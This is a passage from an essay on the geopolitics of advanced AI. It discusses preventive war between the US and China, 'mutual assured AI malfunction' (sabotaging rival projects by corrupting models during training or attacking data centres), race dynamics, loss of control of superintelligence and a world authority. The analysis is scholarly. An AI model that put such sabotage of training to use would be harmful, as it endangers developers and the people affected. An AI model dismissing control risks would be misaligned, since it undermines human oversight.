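China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, a much more peaceful record than the American one, but it has also had much less power to use far from home. It restricted imports from Australia after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and its ships regularly confront Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. Its government has imprisoned large numbers of Uyghurs, and its citizens cannot vote it out. There is little reason to expect China to handle unchecked power better than the United States would.

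Republican philosophers disagree about whether China's government has any claim to be free from domination. Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have such a claim. *The Domination of States* replies that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, because the people lose their power to decide how to organise themselves politically. If so, an American conquest of China would wrong the Chinese people even if their present rulers had no right to rule.

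A Chinese-led bloc would probably prevent some abuses of power by the United States but enable others by China. Countries would gain most if both sides wanted their support and they could leave either side. A group of democratic middle powers strong enough to stay independent of both would be safer for these countries, but much harder to build.

### More rivals and preventive war

More powers mean more pairs of states that might fight. Two powers make one pair, while five make ten. Each pair may have less reason to fight if others would punish an attacker, but alliances can turn a small war into a large one. Some scholars who prefer a balance of power to dominance therefore think two great powers are safer than five.

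A shift of power between rivals can be more dangerous than the number of rivals. It can lead to a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Thucydides thought that Athens' growing power, and Sparta's fear of it, made war between the two inevitable.

A rising state and its rival may fail to agree on a deal, even though war is so destructive that both should prefer one. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in 1995. The rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell generalised the argument in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly by a large amount.

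Imagine two states that share an income of 100 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all future income. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, and a war would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year, so fighting is worth 40 a year. If each year's income is worth 5 per cent less to it than the previous year's, all later years together are worth 19 times this one. Each percentage point by which its chance of victory falls over the coming year therefore costs it 19. To keep the peace this year, the rising state must give it at least

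40 + 19 × (fall in its chance of winning, in percentage points).

The table shows what happens if that chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent at different speeds:

| Time taken | Fall in the first year | Payment needed in the first year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 40 points | 800 | War |
| 10 years | 4 points | 116 | War |
| 20 years | 2 points | 78 | Peace is possible |
| 40 years | 1 point | 59 | Peace is possible |

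In the first two rows, the rising state could hand over the entire 100 and still not give enough. A slower shift lets it make concessions gradually, while the declining state keeps enough power each year to punish a broken promise. The numbers are invented, but they show that a decade may not be slow enough. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the declining state may lose more in a war than it could hope to win, so it would have no reason to attack even if power shifted overnight.

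Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop a rival's AI programme. But Rendall and colleagues think states might attack anyway if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The danger would be greater in a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances.

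A transition of intermediate speed may be the most dangerous. Delaney points out that a very fast transition could surprise China before it acted, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. A transition lasting months or years would give China both a reason to attack and time to do so. Slowing the transition from weeks to two years could therefore make war more likely, even if slowing it to twenty years made war less likely.

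Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is more optimistic. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he expects discoveries to still need years of testing and production. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or when its rival had a clear reason to attack immediately. But he acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as reality, so a government that wrongly expected a sudden leap might still attack.

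### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang presented this danger as a source of stability. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or risk losing control of one. A government that expected sabotage would therefore not attempt such a project.

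Hendrycks and colleagues called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, first with computer viruses and then with missiles. They thought this was already roughly the situation, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. To prevent misunderstandings, they wanted governments to explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

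If sabotage worked, it could preserve several centres of power without a coalition, because a single determined rival could stop the leader. Middle powers might benefit from Chinese sabotage without taking part, although they would have no say in when it happened.

Delaney broke the prediction into three claims and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
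- China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Together these estimates, which are personal judgements, give about a 25 per cent chance that the arrangement holds. One weak point is that the United States could expand its computing power in steps so small that China never saw a clear reason to attack. A slow transition would make this easier, though it would also make an attack less necessary if China could keep up.

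Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under this proposal, each side must be ready to strike first based on uncertain intelligence. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their own systems so that neither has to rely entirely on the promise. This seems less likely to start a war, but it would do less to stop a country that was pulling ahead in AI.

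Delaney suggests comparing possible futures by how good they would be and how likely people would be to keep control of AI. Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control if the United States races ahead alone and an 80 per cent chance if rivals force a slowdown, but the slowdown carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophic war. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 72 per cent with rivals and 60 per cent without them. If both disasters are worth nothing, a future with several powers is the better choice if it would be at least 83 per cent as good as one led by the United States. Someone who thinks rivals would speed up AI would reach the opposite conclusion.

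### Races and dangerous weapons

Rivalry may well speed up the transition to advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the least careful competitor has an advantage in a race. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety harder. Before the first atomic test, scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton considered a risk above three in a million unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent because losing to a rival would seem worse.

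Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's AI is less likely to cause a disaster if the team was careful. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take more risks.

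Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the danger of racing, and wanted the United States to build a large lead and use part of it for safety work. A six-month delay would leave a country ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two weeks. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States get so far ahead, and that Washington would use the time for safety, in which the Trump administration had shown little interest. They also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and blame American companies and officials for much of the talk of a race.

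Middle powers could make racing worse by launching their own projects, or reduce it by pressing the United States and China to slow down. They could also share safety research. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share useful safety methods. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

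Access to dangerous weapons is a different problem, because small groups as well as states might use them. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that advanced AI could help such a group design a disease. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a virus can spread before anyone develops a cure. They think the same is true of cyberattacks on power grids and water systems, because operators may take years to fix software flaws. They recommend spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour catastrophic attacks.

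A world can have several powerful states without giving everyone access to such tools, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed. Spreading power while restricting access is harder for countries that rely on published models, because publishing a model prevents foreign governments from switching it off but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. Middle powers could reduce this conflict by running models on their own secure computers and sharing them only with each other. That would protect their independence almost as well as using published models, but only the richer ones could afford it.

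### Russell's world authority

In August 1945, less than two weeks after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only an international authority with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. He hoped that states would agree to create one. If they would not, he thought that the United States using its temporary lead to disarm everyone else would be less desirable than agreement, but better than the destruction of civilisation.

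Over the next few years, he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Hendrycks and colleagues say he proposed preventive nuclear strikes, although scholars dispute how far he meant to go. Once both sides had large arsenals, he campaigned for nuclear disarmament.

Around 1950, Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with the extinction of humanity, a catastrophic fall in its population or a world government. None of these happened. Nuclear-armed states learned to avoid fighting each other directly, and nobody built a missile defence good enough to make a first strike attractive. Superintelligence might change that, so the failed prediction is only limited comfort.

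His argument is stronger when applied to long periods. If the risk of a catastrophic war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 61 per cent over 50 years but less than 1 per cent over 500. An order with several centres of power that seems stable for a lifetime may still be very dangerous if it has to last for centuries.

The same arithmetic applies to a world authority. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 200 years. No outside state could then help its victims or offer them refuge. Immanuel Kant preferred separate states because he feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. A modern despotism might not collapse, because it could use superintelligence to watch its subjects and suppress revolts.

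Republicans disagree on the question too. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that states cannot protect themselves from domination by balancing one another's power, and that people must therefore work towards a global state. Pettit assumes that separate states will continue, because a government that abolished itself would let another take its territory. Wood has a point about small states, which a balance between great powers often leaves exposed, as it did Melos. But a global state would make people freer only if they could control it, and nobody has shown how eight billion people would control a government that ran on superintelligence.

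### Between one power and many

Davidson proposes a less extreme arrangement, in which a superintelligence would refuse to attack other states. Forethought also suggests training it to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI, which would protect them from poverty relative to the United States as well as from conquest.

Republican theory offers a useful test for such designs. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A constrained superintelligence would pass this test if other countries had helped to write its instructions and could check that it followed them. If Washington alone could change the instructions, the superintelligence would be more like the kind master, who dominates people even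 when he treats them well.

States could also create a shared authority that controls only the few weapons and AI projects that might destroy everyone, and leaves everything else to separate states. This would address Russell's main worry while keeping the variety and places of refuge that a plural order offers. The authority would still need enough force to stop a great power from breaking the rules, and any body that strong could try to extend its powers. Putting different groups of countries in charge of its inspectors, judges and armed forces would make that harder.

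The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials and inspected every country, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of cheats. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and objected to losing its veto. Each feared that the other would keep its advantage and break its promise, which is the problem Fearon later described. A similar authority for AI would have a better chance if the leading states transferred control in many small steps, none large enough to leave one side defenceless against the other. That would take years, and the leader would have to begin while it still had something to fear from the others.
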